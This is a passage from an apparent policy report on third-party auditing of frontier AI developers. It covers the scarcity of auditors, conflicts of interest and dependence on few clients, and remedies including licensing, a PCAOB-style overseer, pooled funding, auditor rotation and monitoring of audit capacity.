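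Developers that already qualify under the Illinois Act may also all be looking for auditors at the same time, because each will have to retain one from 1 January 2028. Confidentiality rules can further reduce the supply of auditors. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the six METR employees at Anthropic work separately from the rest of METR, and even colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see their work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it hard for METR to share what the team learns with people reviewing another developer.

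### Auditors with only a few clients

Having few developers makes it possible to review them all, but it is bad for the auditors' independence. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, expressed the auditor's concern to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?" A large accounting firm can survive losing one of its thousands of clients, but a specialist AI auditor might have only three, and losing one over an unfavourable report could cost it a third of its income.

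Under the international ethics code for accountants, a firm needs extra safeguards to protect its independence if one publicly important client provides more than 15 percent of its fees for two years running. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers, and charged each the same fee, would need at least seven clients to stay below that limit. If there are only eight such developers, one organization would be auditing almost the whole industry. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

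A large consulting firm avoids this dependence because it has thousands of other clients, but it may have other business with the developer. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in their evaluation partnership, The Straits Times reports. Accenture already works with another part of Anthropic to promote business use of Anthropic's AI tools. More than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. Whether Accenture meets that test depends on what "significant" means. The Illinois Act raises a similar question because it doesn't define "financial interest".

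METR says it takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use significant free access to the companies' models, and has acknowledged that this access and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some developers' staff and that some people on one project had close personal relationships with such staff. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

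These ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had some contact with the industry. Disclosure helps readers allow for a tie but doesn't remove it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes a more direct conflict: an assessor who used to work for a developer may still own shares in it that they cannot sell for years. An auditor should keep such a person off that developer's audit, and should let them work on a competitor's only if it is satisfied that they have no reason to favour or harm that competitor.

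A few firms can also shape the standard they are audited against, since an auditor who has to apply "best practices" may have only five companies' practices to draw on. CNBC reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said he had met one of the federal bill's sponsors to express support for its licensed verifiers. OpenAI may have good reasons for supporting them, but smaller developers and the public rarely get such a meeting.

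Prospective auditors have influence too. People from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and SaferAI contributed to the paper that proposed the AI Assurance Levels. The paper's lead author, Miles Brundage, runs AVERI, an institute that endorsed the Illinois audit bill, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes. It makes sense for people who have done audits to help write the standards, but a regulator should still have someone without a stake in the market check whether the standards require too little of auditors or more work than the risk justifies.

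### Weighing the remedies

Licensing would let a government exclude unqualified auditors and remove those who do poor work. Fathom argues that competing licensed verifiers would improve their methods faster than a legislature could rewrite a law. Its chief executive acknowledges the risk of verifiers "rubber-stamping" to please the companies that pay them, and sees government oversight as the safeguard. Competition does not remove that risk while developers choose the verifier, so licensing works best when the regulator assigns the verifier or can at least veto the developer's choice.

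California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the two bills on certifiers and auditors in September 2026, according to CNBC. The state register should make auditors easier to find and complaints about them easier to trace, but being on it won't show that an auditor is competent.

**An overseer of auditors** could catch leniency that a licensing test would miss. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, with government approval of its standards and the power to revoke accreditation. It could repeat part of an audit and compare the results. With only eight audits a year, it could examine all of them, which the PCAOB cannot do with audits of company accounts. But it would need some of the same scarce experts as the auditors, and it could have its own conflicts of interest. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired people from the PCAOB and used leaked information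 about which of its audits the inspectors would examine. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors, and the KPMG case suggests that the overseer's staff need them too.

Pooled or public payment would do the most to make auditors less dependent on their clients. Anthropic, which is paying for Accenture's work directly, says that in the long term the money "should come from pooled or government sources". Koivula and Tlaie recommend learning from the German inspection bodies now known as TÜV. After a brewery's boiler exploded in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. A pool of only five to eight developers would be less secure, because one large developer could threaten to leave. A compulsory fee, set by law and collected by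 the regulator, would remove that threat. American public companies already pay such a fee to fund the PCAOB, although they still choose and pay their own auditors. Evaluators who are given free access to models would also need a legal right to that access, so that they don't depend on the developer's goodwill.

Rotating auditors limits how close they can get to a client. American rules require the lead partner on a public company's audit to step down after five years, but let the firm stay. That is probably the right model for AI. If only four organizations can do the work and two have conflicts, forcing a developer to change firms could leave it with one choice. Each new firm would also spend weeks learning how the developer operates.

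**Review by the regulator's own staff** means the reviewers aren't paid by the company they review. The bank reviews worked this way, and the agencies could impose restrictions when a bank did not respond. But government reviewers can be too few or too trusting, as the approval of Enbridge's oil spill plan showed, and public salaries make it hard to compete with AI companies for staff. A regulator could divide the work. Two or three employees could do the paper review for every developer and read the auditors' reports, while licensed auditors did a controls audit of all eight developers each year and added technical testing at three. By the budget above, all of this would take about 15 full-time people, or about 24 if auditors also repeated parts of the controls audit after major changes. Eight developers are few enough to make this arrangement workable, although five would go without the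 technical tests each year.

**Monitoring auditor capacity** would show whether even that much is possible. Under the House bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would track whether the market has enough capacity. Besides counting licensed organizations, the office should ask how many people can lead a technical audit, how many of them have conflicts at each developer, how long developers wait for an auditor, and how many working days the auditor gets. If there are too few auditors, the regulator could stagger the deadlines and send the available auditors to the riskiest developers first. It should also publish the names of the developers whose audits it has postponed, so that nobody mistakes a missing report for a clean one.
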